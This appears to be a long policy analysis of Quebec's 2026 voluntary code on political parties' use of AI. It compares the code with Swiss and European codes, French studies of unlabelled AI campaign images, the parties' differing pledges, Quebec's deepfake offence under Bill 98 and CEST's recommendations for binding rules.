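Five Swiss parties had already made a similar agreement in 2023, according to Régis and colleagues. They promised to be transparent about their use of AI and not to use it to denigrate others. The second promise is simpler than anything in Quebec's code on attacks against rivals. A satirical deepfake of an opponent could break the Swiss rule even if every viewer understood that it was fake. In Quebec, the party could argue that it did not intend to mislead. The Swiss agreement did not include every party in the federal parliament, which has more than five.

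The European code is a larger precedent. The European political parties jointly signed it before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, and it included specific provisions on AI. These parties are federations of national parties. Voters in France or Germany choose among national parties, which run their own campaigns and may belong to a European party. The signatories therefore mostly did not design the posters or run the social media accounts, and national parties had to apply the code before it could affect what voters saw.

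Régis and her co-authors mention efforts to create similar codes in the United Kingdom and some subnational jurisdictions, but do not describe the results. They cite the Swiss and European codes to show that rival parties can agree on rules for AI. The codes are useful evidence because many people would doubt that such agreement is possible, but they do not show that the parties later followed the rules.

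Régis has reportedly called Quebec's code a first in Canada. The brief names no earlier Canadian code, which is consistent with the claim, though the claim also depends on whether a code counts from its publication or from its endorsement. Either way, there was no earlier Canadian code to learn from, and the better evidence on what parties do comes from France.

### What French parties published in 2024 and 2026

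AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates AI and online platforms, has twice examined how French parties use generative AI. Its 2024 study covered the European Parliament election and the legislative elections that followed within weeks. The researchers reviewed the official social media accounts of every French party and coalition. They found that right-wing parties used AI-generated images to amplify messages against the European Union and immigrants, and that none of the AI-generated images were labelled.

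The second study, AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026), applied the same approach to the municipal elections of March 2026 but included only parties competing in them. It covered posts from the parties' official accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube between 14 January and 14 March, the day before the first round.

Most of the AI-generated content still had no label. AI Forensics reports a "majority" without giving a percentage, so the improvement on 2024 could be anything from slight to considerable. The parties also used AI more routinely, increasingly for campaign material that people would once have made. Some of the images looked like photographs, while others were cartoons that reinforced a party's main messages, including opposition to immigration.

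AI Forensics found the heaviest use on the right and far right. It named Éric Zemmour's party, Reconquête, and President Emmanuel Macron's party, Renaissance, which many observers place in the centre. It found one instance from the Communist Party.

Some of the unlabelled posts contained a watermark such as SynthID, an invisible signal that Google's AI tools put in the images they produce. These files already contained evidence that the images were artificial, but neither the party nor the platform had used it to alert viewers. AI Forensics points out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce risks to elections, including through clear labels on AI content. The poor result therefore counts against the platforms as well as the parties, and against a binding law as much as voluntary promises.

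The true share of unlabelled material may be higher than the researchers measured. They could have missed convincing AI images that had no label or detectable watermark, because such images can pass for ordinary photographs. Nearly all the material they missed would be unlabelled, since a label makes AI content easy to identify.

French parties published unlabelled AI images during the 2024 European election, for which the European code was written. This counts against the hope that a promise by European federations would soon change what national parties put online. But it is not a clean test of the code, because the signatories were European parties, while the sample included French parties of every kind and also covered the legislative elections, which were outside the code's purpose. It is also unknown how the parties would have behaved without the code.

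The 2026 study is even less of a test of the European parties' code, since they wrote it for the 2024 vote and not for French municipal elections. It does show what parties do when labelling is mostly left to them. The change from no labels to some labels may not be a real trend, because the two studies used different samples and the 2024 finding was about images, while the 2026 one was about AI-generated content in general.

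A missing label also does not necessarily mean that voters were deceived. *L'IA dans les élections municipales 2026*, a research brief on the same French elections, treats AI-made posters, chatbots that answer questions about a party's programme, and summaries of documents as legitimate uses. It distinguishes these from confirmed abuses, which included defamatory deepfakes, misleading images and fake grassroots support. It also cautions against exaggerating the effects, because research has generally found that mass political communication has limited influence, and it warns that alarm about AI could itself spread distrust. By that standard, an unlabelled cartoon on a campaign poster is a minor matter, and counting missing labels overstates the harm.

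### How far the French evidence applies to Quebec

Quebec's code has a clear advantage over the European one because the parties that endorsed it also run the campaigns and the official accounts. Each party also issued a public statement under the name of a leader or senior figure, so none can easily claim it didn't know about the promise. The weak point in Quebec is the link between party headquarters and the candidates and volunteers who post from their own accounts. AI Forensics looked only at official accounts, so its studies don't cover this group.

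The French results on labels are discouraging for a different reason. Quebec's code exempts anything a person has approved, so in 2026 the endorsing parties could have published as many AI images as the French parties did, left most of them unlabelled, and still kept their promise. A study that found few labels in Quebec would therefore not prove that anyone had broken the code. A party that fully obeyed the labelling clause might also look no more open to voters than Reconquête did.

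The duty to authenticate messages would be easier to check. A researcher could look for the party's mark on every image it posted during the campaign, without needing to know who approved the image or what they intended.

The French studies also show that outsiders can do a good deal of monitoring without the parties' permission. AI Forensics used only public posts from five platforms over two months. Quebec has five major parties, so a university team could manage a similar study, and the monitoring group proposed in the code could start with one. Such a study would miss targeted emails and private messages, which are among the uses of AI that worried Boine most. To monitor these, the group would need the parties to hand over records that the code does not require them to keep.

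## What each party says it agreed to

Four parties endorsed the same code, but two described it as a promise not to use AI at all. IVADO published a statement from each party with its August announcement and did not comment on the differences. The CAQ's statement gives a very different impression of the code from the Liberals'.

### Four descriptions of one code

Brigitte Legault, the CAQ's director, wrote that her party had endorsed the proposal when first approached, because of the values the code promotes. She added, "We have therefore committed to not using artificial intelligence during the election campaign."

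With the word "therefore", Legault presented abstention as a consequence of endorsing the code, but the code does not ask for it. One of its four headings is "Responsible use", and its chatbot clause is addressed to parties that have a chatbot. In the French preamble, IVADO and CEIMIA even treat it as beyond doubt that AI can benefit democracy. A party is free to promise more than the code asks, and Legault may have meant to do that.

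Her pledge is also limited to the campaign, which began three days later, and doesn't cover any use of AI by the CAQ in the months before. It has no exceptions, so even using an AI spelling corrector during the campaign would break it.

Ruba Ghazal of QS welcomed the endorsement by writing that an agreement among "all parties" not to use AI "for electoral purposes" was more than necessary. She didn't claim, in the original French either, that such an agreement existed. But because she was welcoming the endorsement, most readers would take her sentence as a description of what the parties had just accepted. Read that way, it is wrong, since the code permits AI on conditions and the PCQ had not endorsed the code.

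"Electoral purposes" is also broader than the CAQ's "during the election campaign". It would rule out using AI to analyse voters a year before the vote, which the CAQ's pledge doesn't cover.

Charles Milliard, the Liberal leader, took nearly the opposite view. He wrote that Quebec must fully embrace the opportunities of AI while demanding that its use in politics be "transparent, responsible and secure". Those words correspond to three of the code's four headings, which implies that parties will use AI. He described the code most accurately but made the vaguest promise. He did not say what the Liberals would use AI for or how voters would find out, so anyone who wants to hold the party to something specific has to rely on the code.

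Pascal Paradis, the PQ's critic for the reform of democratic institutions, wrote that democratic debate should rest on truthful information and that disinformation on social media, particularly when AI generates it, too often erodes trust. He committed the PQ to respecting the code but did not indicate whether the party would use AI itself.

The code addresses only part of this concern, since it does little about false material from people outside the parties. It also doesn't require parties to be truthful in general. For example, the code doesn't apply if a staff member invents a statistic for a leaflet without using AI.

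The differences are easier to see with particular cases.

| What the party does | The code | CAQ statement | QS statement | PLQ statement | PQ statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot to translate a leaflet during the campaign; staff check the result | Allowed, with no label | Broken | Broken | Kept, if the party is open about it | Kept, if the translation is accurate |
| Publishes an AI-made drawing of a future hospital during the campaign; staff approved it and left off the label | Allowed | Broken | Broken | Doubtful, since the party hid its use of AI | Probably kept, if nobody could take it for a photograph |
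| Uses AI to sort supporters by their likely concerns, months before the campaign | Allowed, if they agreed to the collection of their data | Not covered | Broken | Kept, if the party is open about it and protects the data | Not covered |

The CAQ made its promise publicly, so a voter could reasonably hold the party to it whether or not the code required it. But a CAQ candidate who posted the hospital drawing would have broken the party's pledge without violating the code.

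A party that used no AI would automatically satisfy most of the code's commitments on transparency and responsible use. It would still have to mark its messages as authentic, help develop a common labelling system, report fakes and attacks, and train its people in the risks of AI. Legault and Ghazal promised more than the code asks on the use of AI, but neither mentioned any of these other duties.

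In the announcement, the code's promoters did not correct the two parties. Sophie Fallaha of CEIMIA praised the parties for agreeing to "govern their use of artificial intelligence", which describes the code well but does not fit the two parties that had just renounced using AI. Catherine Régis wrote of a "shared commitment". The parties do share a commitment to the code's text, but a journalist would have needed to ask each one whether it would use AI in the campaign.

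### The case for a campaign without AI

Ghazal gave the fullest argument for abstention. She wrote that people increasingly struggle to tell manipulated images, edited videos and AI-generated text from authentic content. She also wrote that an election campaign should bring together people, ideas and convictions, and should not be "a competition between algorithms".

Her party had already criticized generative AI in another field. Lapointe (2026), in *AI*, reported that the QS member Alexandre Leduc presented a motion in the National Assembly on 18 February that described the technology as a direct threat. He was responding to the Regroupement pour l'art humain, a group that promotes art made by people. This helps explain Ghazal's tone, but QS does not reject AI in every field, and her position on elections is stricter than the party's platform. The platform calls for a regulatory framework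 for AI based on transparency, privacy and copyright, according to Hackfest's *Élection québécoise 2026* (2026), a comparison of the parties' digital promises by a Quebec cybersecurity group.

The practical argument for abstaining from AI is that outsiders can catch a violation more easily. To show that a party broke the code's labelling clause, a critic has to know whether anyone on the campaign reviewed the message, and to show that it broke the deepfake clause, the critic has to prove intent. If a party has promised to use no AI, the critic only has to show that one image was made with AI, and the party can't defend itself by explaining who approved it or why.

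Abstaining from AI-made video could also help a party disown fakes. If the CAQ never publishes AI-made video, then any that appears under its logo is either a fake or a broken promise. A party that publishes such videos every day finds fakes harder to disown, because its supporters are used to seeing its leader in invented scenes. The advantage of abstaining is modest because it depends on viewers knowing about the promise and realising that the video is AI-made.

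Outsiders can't check most campaign work for AI use. A speech that a chatbot drafted and a person edited looks like any other speech, and nobody outside the office can see who used AI to summarise a poll. The promise is fairly easy to check for some pictures, recordings and videos, but close to impossible to check for text and internal work, so a party could keep it where outsiders can check and ignore it elsewhere.

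Abstaining from AI doesn't eliminate borderline cases either. It shifts them from how a party used AI to what counts as AI, which the code also leaves open. Legault did not define the term, and if her promise is read literally, a party with 127 candidates probably could not have kept it for even a day. A sensible reading would limit the promise to generative AI, and perhaps to what the party publishes, but the party would then have to draw the kind of line that a total ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

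A total ban also treats very different acts alike. If it covers both automatic captions and a fake recording of a rival, critics can embarrass a party over the captions, and voters who hear about several trivial violations may ignore a serious one later.

### The case for disclosed use

Milliard did not list the uses he had in mind, but good ones are easy to imagine. A candidate in a Montreal riding might want the same leaflet in French, English, Spanish and Arabic. A campaign could use AI to caption its videos for deaf voters or to put a long platform into plain language for people who have trouble reading. These uses make a party's proposals accessible to more people, and a party that gave them up on principle would make its campaign less open to some voters.

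A large campaign can afford to hire a translator and a graphic designer, while a first-time candidate with two volunteers often can't. A ban on AI would hurt the smaller campaign more, and so might entrench the parties that already have staff.

It may also be unrealistic to expect parties to avoid AI. An introduction to AI in politics on the website of RECEF, a network of election bodies in French-speaking countries, points out that campaigns have long used technology to find supporters and communicate strategically. They already collect a great deal of data by knocking on doors and following conversations online. The introduction predicts that parties and civil society groups will experiment with machine learning as it becomes more accessible. If that is right, parties are more likely to keep a promise to be open about using AI during a campaign than a promise not to use it.

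But the code only weakly supports Milliard's word "transparent", because it doesn't require labels on anything a person has approved. The Liberals could have complied with every clause and still left voters with little idea where they used AI.

Suppose a campaign uses a machine to translate a French leaflet into Arabic, but no one on the campaign reads Arabic. If a manager approves the translation because the French original was fine, that approval seems to remove the duty to label it. Under the code, Arabic readers may then be the voters least likely to be told that a machine translated their leaflet, although they most need to know because nobody on the campaign could check it.

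AI tools can help campaigns with small budgets produce decent leaflets, but they also let two volunteers produce fifty versions of a misleading one. Disclosing the use of AI informs voters of it but does not make the message more accurate.

A better rule than either would probably treat different kinds of content differently. Abstaining from AI makes the most sense for realistic images, video and voices of people, where outsiders have some chance of detecting AI and a viewer's mistake does the most harm. It makes the least sense for captions, translation and drafting, because a ban there is nearly impossible to check and would take something useful away from voters. A party could promise never to publish realistic AI-made scenes of real people and to list its other uses of AI on its website. None of the four parties promised this, though the Liberals could have without contradicting anything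 Milliard wrote.

The parties disagree about more than the use of AI in campaigns and in their own offices. Hébert-Bernier (2026) reported in *Élections* in early September that Quebec's main parties also differed on the place of AI in society and in the state.

### The PQ's condition

According to a *La Presse* headline of 24 March, which IVADO and CEIMIA list with the coverage of their code, the PQ would support limits on AI only if Éric Duhaime agreed. The headline used the verb "encadrer", which means to set limits and could refer to a law or a code. The PQ's position may also have been more nuanced than a short headline could convey.

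On the same day, the Assembly adopted its motion in favour of the code. IVADO reported that the vote was unanimous, so no PQ member can have voted against it. The PQ's position may still be consistent, because a party can want everyone to sign without wanting to sign before the others have agreed.

The worry behind such a condition is reasonable. Suppose the PQ has renounced deceptive deepfakes and a rival has not. Five days before the vote, the rival posts a convincing fake recording of the PQ's leader. The code gives the PQ no procedure for a complaint against a party that never signed, and a court might not act in time. The PQ can deny that the recording is real, but it has given up responding with a deepfake of its own, and the rival knew this when it decided to publish.

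How much this matters depends on what a party gives up by signing. A party that had no plans to deceive anyone would give up very little by signing first, because the code permits most of what a campaign would want to do with AI.

The problem is more serious for the CAQ and QS, if their statements are taken at face value. They renounced all AI in the campaign, but the PCQ had endorsed nothing, and the text the Liberals had endorsed lets them use AI. Ghazal's emphasis on "all parties" makes sense, because a ban on AI puts a party at a disadvantage unless its rivals accept the same ban. Yet the PQ, the party known to have set a condition, did not promise in its statement to give up AI.

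A condition of this kind also gives a veto to the last party to decide. If all four parties had insisted on Duhaime's agreement, his refusal would have left Quebec without an endorsed code. International treaties often deal with this problem by taking effect once a certain number of states have ratified them. The code has no such threshold, and nothing in it makes one party's promises depend on another's.

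There is a good reason not to add a reciprocity condition. Reciprocity makes sense for a truce, in which each side gives something up for the other's benefit. But a party that publishes a deceptive deepfake wrongs the voters who believe it as well as the rival it depicts, and those voters did nothing to release the party from its promise. Milliard described the Liberals' endorsement as a commitment to citizens and to democracy. If the code is such a commitment, the PCQ's absence does not justify deception by the other parties. Its absence might still be a fair reason to reconsider the stricter promise to use no AI at all, since a party that uses AI honestly wrongs nobody.

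By August the PQ had dropped its condition, or at least stopped acting on it, though the PCQ still hadn't endorsed the code. The previous October, only the CAQ and QS had backed even the principles. Now both of them and the Liberals were ready to endorse the text. If the PQ had held out, it and the PCQ would have been the only major parties outside the code, with a campaign about to start. That would be a strong incentive for any party, but Paradis did not give it as a reason. In his statement he mentioned neither the PCQ nor the earlier condition, and presented the decision as true to the PQ's history of transparency and rigour.

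### The PCQ's position

In August, the PCQ reportedly said it would use AI responsibly without formally adhering to the code, and that talks could follow after the election. Its refusal to sign is not a claim that it is free to deceive voters.

The PCQ's promise resembles Milliard's in substance, since both accept AI in politics and call for responsibility. But Milliard attached his to a text, which a journalist could quote against the Liberals if they used AI to create false accounts. If the PCQ created such accounts with AI, most people would call it irresponsible, but the party would be arguing about the meaning of a word it had never defined. This difference matters because the only sanction in the campaign is bad publicity.

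The PCQ's wider programme doesn't explain its decision. Hackfest judged the party's digital platform the most detailed of any party's and described it as an efficiency plan. The platform would relax Law 25, Quebec's privacy law, for small businesses. That proposal has no obvious bearing on whether a party should sign a voluntary code about its own campaign, even if it could be read as a sign of a general dislike of regulation.

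Postponing the talks left the PCQ without specific commitments during the campaign that prompted the endorsements. The delay matters less for later elections, because the code has no deadline for signing and the party could still ask for changes before it signs, as IVADO had invited it to do in 2025.

The PCQ would also enter any talks as a much larger party. Bergeron (2026), in *Quebec Conservative leader says his newly elected members will make mistakes*, reported from the swearing-in on 22 October that it now had the second-largest opposition caucus. The great majority of its members were newcomers, several had already caused confusion and controversy, and Duhaime told Quebecers to expect some mistakes. Training in the risks of AI would be useful to such a caucus whether or not the party endorses the code.

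The new seat counts matter even more if the talks move from the code to legislation. The PQ government is four seats short of a majority, so it needs support from at least one other party to pass a bill, and the PCQ's 19 members would be enough.

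## The case for binding rules

Quebec already had a law against some political deepfakes when the four parties endorsed the code. Jean-François Roberge, then the minister responsible for democratic institutions, introduced Bill 98 in the spring of 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale du Québec's *Bill 98, An Act to amend the Election Act* (2025), the bill received assent on 30 May 2025 and came into force, with some exceptions, on 1 July 2026. That was eight weeks before the campaign, so the 5 October election was the first general election under the new rules.

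Supporters of binding rules therefore want to add to existing law. Their main complaint is that the authorities can fine someone for a fake video years after the vote but have no quick way to get it taken offline.

### The false-information offence

When Roberge introduced the bill, he said it was aimed at people and organisations that spread "information that they know to be false" to disrupt an election or influence the vote, as CJME reported. The offence in force is narrower than that. Section 556.0.1 of Élections Québec's *Election Act* (2026) applies to only four kinds of content:

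- false information about how the election works, such as who can vote, when and where to vote, the financing rules, the count or the results;
- impersonation, or a false image or voice, of a candidate, a party leader, a leadership candidate, a member of the Assembly, the Chief Electoral Officer, his staff or an election officer;
- false information about a politician's citizenship, place of birth, education, professional qualifications or membership of a group;
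- a false claim that a politician has been found guilty of an offence.

The prosecutor must prove that the person intended to influence the result, disturb the election or compromise public trust in it. That should be easy to show against a party, since nearly everything a party publishes during a campaign is meant to influence the result. It is harder to prove that the person knew the content was false. For a false image or voice, the prosecutor must also prove an intent to deceive the public or mislead it about whether the image or voice is authentic. Parody and satire are exempt.

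The section doesn't mention AI, but it covers a false recording of a party leader whether someone cloned the voice with AI or hired an impressionist. It doesn't cover an invented statistic about housing, or a realistic video of a riot that never happened if the video shows none of the listed people. The code's ban on deceptive AI messages covers both, provided the party meant to deceive.

Éducaloi's *Changes in the Law*, a plain-language guide for the public, makes the offence look broader than it is. It lists the forbidden purposes but omits most of the subjects, so a reader could think any deliberate falsehood meant to sway the election is illegal. Most false claims about a rival's policies are legal under this section.

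An individual faces a fine of $1,000 to $10,000 for a first offence and up to $30,000 for another within ten years. A party or company faces $5,000 to $30,000, and up to $60,000 for a repeat offence. A well-funded party could treat such a fine as a campaign cost, but the other consequences are much more severe. A convicted person loses the right to vote, stand for election or do partisan work for five years. A convicted member of the Assembly also loses their seat, because the conviction voids the election.

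The law handles the hypothetical fake hospital recording better than the code does. The volunteer who faked the recording of a rival leader and distributed it to mislead voters would be personally liable. The candidate who shared it believing it was real would not be liable, but sharing it would be an offence if the candidate knew it was fake and meant to deceive people. The code, read literally, might not cover the candidate at all.

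The party itself could still avoid liability. The Act presumes that a party committed an offence if its leader, another officer, its official agent or certain other representatives committed, allowed or tolerated it. The list does not include volunteers or ordinary candidates, so someone would have to show that one of the listed representatives knew about the recording and let it circulate.

### The parties' privacy duties

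The Election Act also restricts what parties do with voters' data. A party may collect only the personal information it needs for elections, political financing or other political activity, and may use it only for those purposes. It needs the person's consent to collect or use the information.

The code's clause covers only consent to collection, so the law is stricter on this point. Suppose a party's software infers from a daycare petition that a parent is easy to persuade. Under the law, the parent could argue that she never agreed to that use of her data, although a broadly worded consent form might defeat the argument.

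The Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy regulator, oversees these rules. A party that uses information about electors for purposes the Act does not allow faces a fine of $15,000 to $150,000. The maximum is five times the fine a party would risk for a first deepfake offence. A judge can add a fine equal to any money the party made from the violation.

Parties also have exemptions that other private organisations don't. They receive the list of electors, and they can keep and add to their databases from one election to the next. They do not have to remove people from a mailing list on request or correct the information they hold about them, so a person whom a party's software wrongly classes as a supporter has no right to have the record changed.

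### The code and the law compared

| | The code | False-information offence | Party privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The four endorsing parties | Everyone, including the PCQ, volunteers and anonymous authors | Every party, independent member and independent candidate |
| What an accuser must prove | A breach of a clause; for deepfakes and deceptive messages, also the party's intent | Knowledge that the content was false and intent to affect the election or trust in it; for a false image or voice, usually also intent to deceive | Collection or use without consent, or for a purpose the Act does not allow |
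| Who investigates | Nobody | The Chief Electoral Officer | The Commission d'accès à l'information; the Chief Electoral Officer can also prosecute misuse |
| How fast | The party must remove content "immediately", but nobody can order it to | Up to seven years to prosecute; no quick removal | Up to seven years to prosecute misuse |
| Penalty | None beyond removal | Fines, loss of political rights for five years, loss of a seat | Fines of up to $150,000 for a party |

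The biggest practical difference between binding rules and the code is the power to investigate. The Chief Electoral Officer can open an inquiry himself or at anyone's request, and must give written reasons if he refuses a request. He has most of the powers of a public inquiry commissioner. He can also ask a judge, without warning the person under investigation, to order a third party such as a platform or an advertising agency to hand over documents. An internal message like "nobody will know it's fake" would settle whether the sender meant to deceive, which outsiders could argue about indefinitely under the code.

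A party could obey section 556.0.1 and still break the code, for example by using fake accounts to praise its real policies or AI messages to exploit voters' vulnerabilities. The law and the code overlap most on deepfakes of politicians, where the law adds an investigator and a penalty to what the parties promised.

### What the Chief Electoral Officer wants

In March 2026, Chief Electoral Officer Jean-François Blanchet reportedly asked for a better legal framework on AI. He had made a wider case for reform in Élections Québec's *Pour une nouvelle vision de la Loi électorale* (2024), after a consultation in which thirteen parties actively participated and the public returned more than 5,000 questionnaires.

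Blanchet argued that lawmakers had amended the 1989 Act piece by piece and never reconsidered it as a whole. He knew a complete rewrite could not be ready for 2026, so he asked for one during the 2026–2030 electoral cycle. The new Act would state its objectives clearly and leave more freedom in how to reach them, so that practices could change with technology without constant amendments.

This flexible approach suits AI because a list of banned techniques would soon be out of date. But a campaign worker who could lose the right to vote for five years needs to know exactly what is forbidden, so flexibility is easier to defend in the design of a label or a register than in the definition of an offence.

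Blanchet welcomed Bill 98 when he appeared before a committee of the Assembly in April 2025. He called the new offence a step in the right direction but warned that it could be hard to apply and that he would probably be unable to prosecute every reported breach (Élections Québec, 2025). The offence depends on his office, and if few cases ever reach a court, parties may come to see the law as little more than another promise.

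He also wants lawmakers to review the Act after every general election, and has promised to publish recommendations each time. The government that passed Bill 98 gave a similar reason for it. In his memorandum to cabinet, *Loi modifiant la Loi électorale*, Roberge (2025) wrote that regular review allows the Act to adapt to the challenges facing democratic processes.

### The nine risks in CEST's opinion

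CEST made the most detailed case for new rules in *Les risques éthiques des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle pour l'intégrité électorale* (2026). It adopted this opinion on 20 March, four days before the Assembly's motion in favour of the code, and published it in May. Guillaume Chicoisne, a scientific adviser at IVADO, chaired the expert committee for the second half of its meetings, and a lawyer from Élections Québec sat on it. CEST takes sole responsibility for the content, but its support for a voluntary code and for a larger role for Élections Québec is not entirely independent of the other bodies in this debate.

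CEST's detailed summary describes nine risks and makes a rough judgment of each.

| Risk | What could happen | CEST's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Online violence | Sexual deepfakes drive candidates, especially women, out of public life | Malicious deepfakes are already very common; candidates are likely targets |
| Political disinformation | Fakes of candidates and parties circulate at key moments | Misleading deepfakes are highly likely, but not able to decide a result directly |
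| Disinformation for chosen groups | Deceptive messages discourage a rival's voters from voting | Not very likely soon, because targeting is still imprecise; serious if it happens |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Automated accounts make a party look more popular than it is | Increasingly likely on a small scale; Quebec is not a priority for foreign states |
| Mass surveillance | People who know they are being profiled stop speaking freely | Much more likely now that powerful monitoring tools are on sale |
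| Fragmented information | Chatbots and targeted messages show each voter only part of the debate | Likely to grow, though people still use varied sources |
| Spread of false information | Chatbots and mass-produced content mislead people without intent | Likely to intensify; limited effect expected on informed voting |
| More precise targeting | Parties spend on a few strategic groups and neglect everyone else | Not yet fully realised; could widen gaps in turnout |
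| Manipulated consultations | Automated submissions flood a public consultation | Highly likely, especially on controversial subjects |

CEST objects to political deepfakes because they make competition between parties unfair, harm the people they show, and damage voters' ability to inform themselves. Its case doesn't depend on deepfakes swinging elections. It thinks they mostly harden the views of a minority who already spend time in online echo chambers. It also warns that people often exaggerate what AI can do, and that the resulting alarm adds to the uncertainty.

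The judgments are qualitative, and CEST gives no probabilities in the summary. Some risks also have little to do with parties, and the present offence doesn't cover them either. For example, an AI company's chatbot could give the wrong polling date without anyone intending the error.

### What CEST would require

CEST makes 21 recommendations: four on rights online, twelve on elections and five on public debate. It addresses them to ministries and public bodies, but they would mainly affect parties, platforms and the makers of AI systems.

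**Parties.** CEST wants mandatory labels on synthetic images, audio and video, and on real ones altered in more than a trivial way. The rule would apply before and during election campaigns. It has no exception for content that a person has approved, so it would close the largest gap in the code's labelling clause. But it leaves out text, so an AI-written email that no one at the party read would need a label under the code but not under this rule.

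Unions, community groups and other participants would have a lighter duty: they might have to label only realistic political deepfakes, not obvious satire. Any AI system that contacts people by phone, text or online to inform them, argue with them or collect data would have to identify itself as AI.

Parties would also have to keep the digital register of their political communications, listing the audience for each message and the tools they used to distribute it. A journalist could then see whether a party had told tenants and landlords different things. CEST would also end the parties' privacy exemptions. It suggests banning the use of some sensitive data for profiling and giving people the right to correct their records and to refuse automated political messages during a campaign.

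CEST still thinks a voluntary code could be useful, but wants Élections Québec and the Assembly's ethics commissioner to guide the drafting. Its version would commit parties to discouraging their supporters from harmful practices, a duty missing from the code that IVADO and CEIMIA wrote. CEST also suggests that parties promise not to buy followers or likes, and asks Élections Québec to study whether a law modelled on consumer protection should ban such purchases.

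Quebec is the only Canadian jurisdiction with a law on illicit content that applies to platforms, according to CEST. The law dates from 2001, before the rise of social networks. It limits platforms' liability for what users post but requires them to remove content they learn is illicit. CEST proposes revising this law, creating a legal mechanism to quickly remove deepfakes of candidates who did not consent to them, and empowering the Chief Electoral Officer to order an end to false statements about the voting process during an election.

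Unlike the offence, neither power would depend on what the author knew or wanted. Proving intent takes much longer than establishing that a candidate did not agree to a video or that the polls close at eight, not six.

CEST argues that the makers of generative AI can't claim the protection given to intermediaries, because their systems create content. It would amend the 2001 law to define these companies' responsibilities, limit malicious uses and require more transparency. Their systems would also have to send voters to a reliable source of election information. The code already asks parties to do this with their own chatbots, but far more people probably ask a general chatbot where to vote than ask a party's chatbot.

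CEST also wants the government to support developing AI systems designed to give voters reliable political information. It asks Élections Québec to monitor online information better and to set up a committee of public bodies to manage threats to elections. That committee would have a clearer mandate than the monitoring group the code proposes, and would not depend on the parties to convene it.

### The objections to legislation

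Any law against false statements gives a public authority some power to decide what is true in a campaign. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on false news in the Zundel case, which Boine cites. Quebec's offence is easier to defend because it covers a short list of subjects, most of them matters of record, and exempts satire. France's Constitutional Council has set similar limits. According to a Sénat document on a French bill, false information must be demonstrably false, and opinions, parody, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggeration don't count.

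Even a short list of subjects for an offence on false statements can be controversial. When a Canadian House of Commons committee studied a federal offence of this kind, the MP Michael Cooper moved to remove preliminary election results from the subjects it covered. Early results can be uncertain, and people may dispute them in good faith. Quebec's offence also covers false information about results, but only if the person knows it is false, so an honest sceptic should be safe from conviction. The risk of an investigation might still keep some people quiet.

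The proposal to remove deepfakes quickly raises a harder problem because it has no exception for satire, and politicians seldom consent to being mocked. The satirical video of a leader auctioning off a hospital would be legal under the current offence, but the leader could demand its removal if consent were the only test. Lawmakers would need to add an exception, and someone would then have to decide within hours whether a video was satire. Labels restrict speech less, since the message stays online, so they seem the better place to start.

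The worry that AI content can't be defined well enough to regulate doesn't apply to the offence, which depends on whether an image or voice is false, not on how someone made it. The worry applies partly to a labelling law, which would need examples of "non-trivial" changes. Université Laval's guide, which exempts cropping and brightness adjustments, shows that a workable list is possible. The Election Act already requires election advertisements to carry certain details, with fines of $500 to $10,000 when they are missing, and an AI label would be one more such detail.

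Critics of the present law are right that enforcement is slow. The campaign lasted 39 days, but a prosecutor can bring a case up to seven years later, by which time a member who won with the help of a fake could have served a full term. CEST's two removal powers are meant to solve this, and it also lists a proposal from the Laboratoire de cyberjustice for an online tribunal. But fast decisions will sometimes be wrong. If a tribunal removed a genuine recording three days before the vote, an appeal a month later would not repair the damage. Quick orders are safest for claims about facts such as polling hours, which Élections Québec can check in minutes.

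Who gives the orders also matters. In May 2024 Blanchet asked the Assembly not to make him responsible for seeking injunctions and bringing prosecutions to protect provincial politicians from threats and harassment, because he feared people would doubt his neutrality (Élections Québec, 2024). Ruling on a deepfake of a party leader days before a vote would raise the same doubts. CEST would give him power over false voting information but does not name him as judge of deepfakes of candidates, which seems sensible. The existing offence already puts him in a difficult position, because he decides whether to prosecute one politician over a fake of another.

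Anonymous and foreign authors are harder to reach. The offence applies to them in principle, and a judge can order a third party to identify an account's owner, but a company abroad may not cooperate and the owner may have used a false name. Removal powers help because they can be used without identifying the author. They still require the platform's cooperation, and it is unclear how much power a province has to secure it. Criminal law and telecommunications are federal matters in Canada, and the largest platforms are foreign companies. CEST replies that its measures are within Quebec's means, and the 2001 law supports this claim, but CEST also concedes that democratic states have little influence over digital spaces. Rules for parties don't have this problem, since parties depend on the province for their authorisation and part of their money.

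### The federal law and the new government in Quebec

The closest Canadian comparison is a federal law, *An Act to amend the Canada Elections Act* (Bill C-25), which received royal assent on 18 June 2026, two months before the Quebec parties endorsed the code. In a Government of Canada statement, Steven MacKinnon, the government's leader in the House of Commons, listed "banning sophisticated deepfakes of electoral actors" among the law's effects. The law governs federal elections, so it did not apply to the Quebec campaign.

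Both governments chose to ban certain deepfakes by law, with Quebec acting a year earlier. Those bans don't settle what to do about chatbots that persuade voters without impersonating anyone. Lin's *Réglementer la persuasion par l'IA* addresses that question for federal law.

By early December 2026, there was no sign that Quebec's PQ government, in office for about six weeks, had tabled a bill on AI in elections or committed itself to CEST's recommendations. According to Hackfest, the PQ was the only party whose platform promised more resources for the Commission d'accès à l'information, for which CEST had also requested stable funding. More money would help the regulator check what parties do with voters' data, but it would not create a labelling rule or a way to remove deepfakes.

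If the government wants new rules, it can discuss them in an advisory committee that the Election Act already provides for, where the Chief Electoral Officer meets three representatives of each authorised party in the Assembly. The committee can advise on any question about the Act except the electoral map, and publish its work. The PCQ now has a right to seats on it, while the CAQ does not.

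## What AI did in the 2026 campaign

Two AI problems stand out in researchers' public statements about the campaign. People posted degrading AI-made videos of party leaders, especially Premier Christine Fréchette, and ChatGPT took much of its voting advice from a hobby website full of errors. In their accounts of 4 September and 8 October, the researchers linked neither problem to a party that had endorsed the code. The code binds only those parties, so it could have done little about either problem.

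The researchers' monitoring does not show that the parties kept their promises. They did not design it to check this, and they did not identify who made most of the videos.

### How researchers watched the campaign

Most of the evidence comes from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a collaboration between McGill University and the University of Toronto that has studied Canada's online information since 2019. In April 2026 it had already identified twenty inauthentic YouTube channels that used AI-generated videos to make Alberta's secession and its annexation by the United States seem normal. The channels had nearly 40 million views in all, and they came down after the observatory published its analysis of 4,474 videos and journalists reported on it.

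The Media Ecosystem Observatory planned to publish weekly assessments for the Quebec election, according to its *2026 Quebec Election* (2026). The first assessment, *Weekly Update 1* (2026), describes the method in detail.

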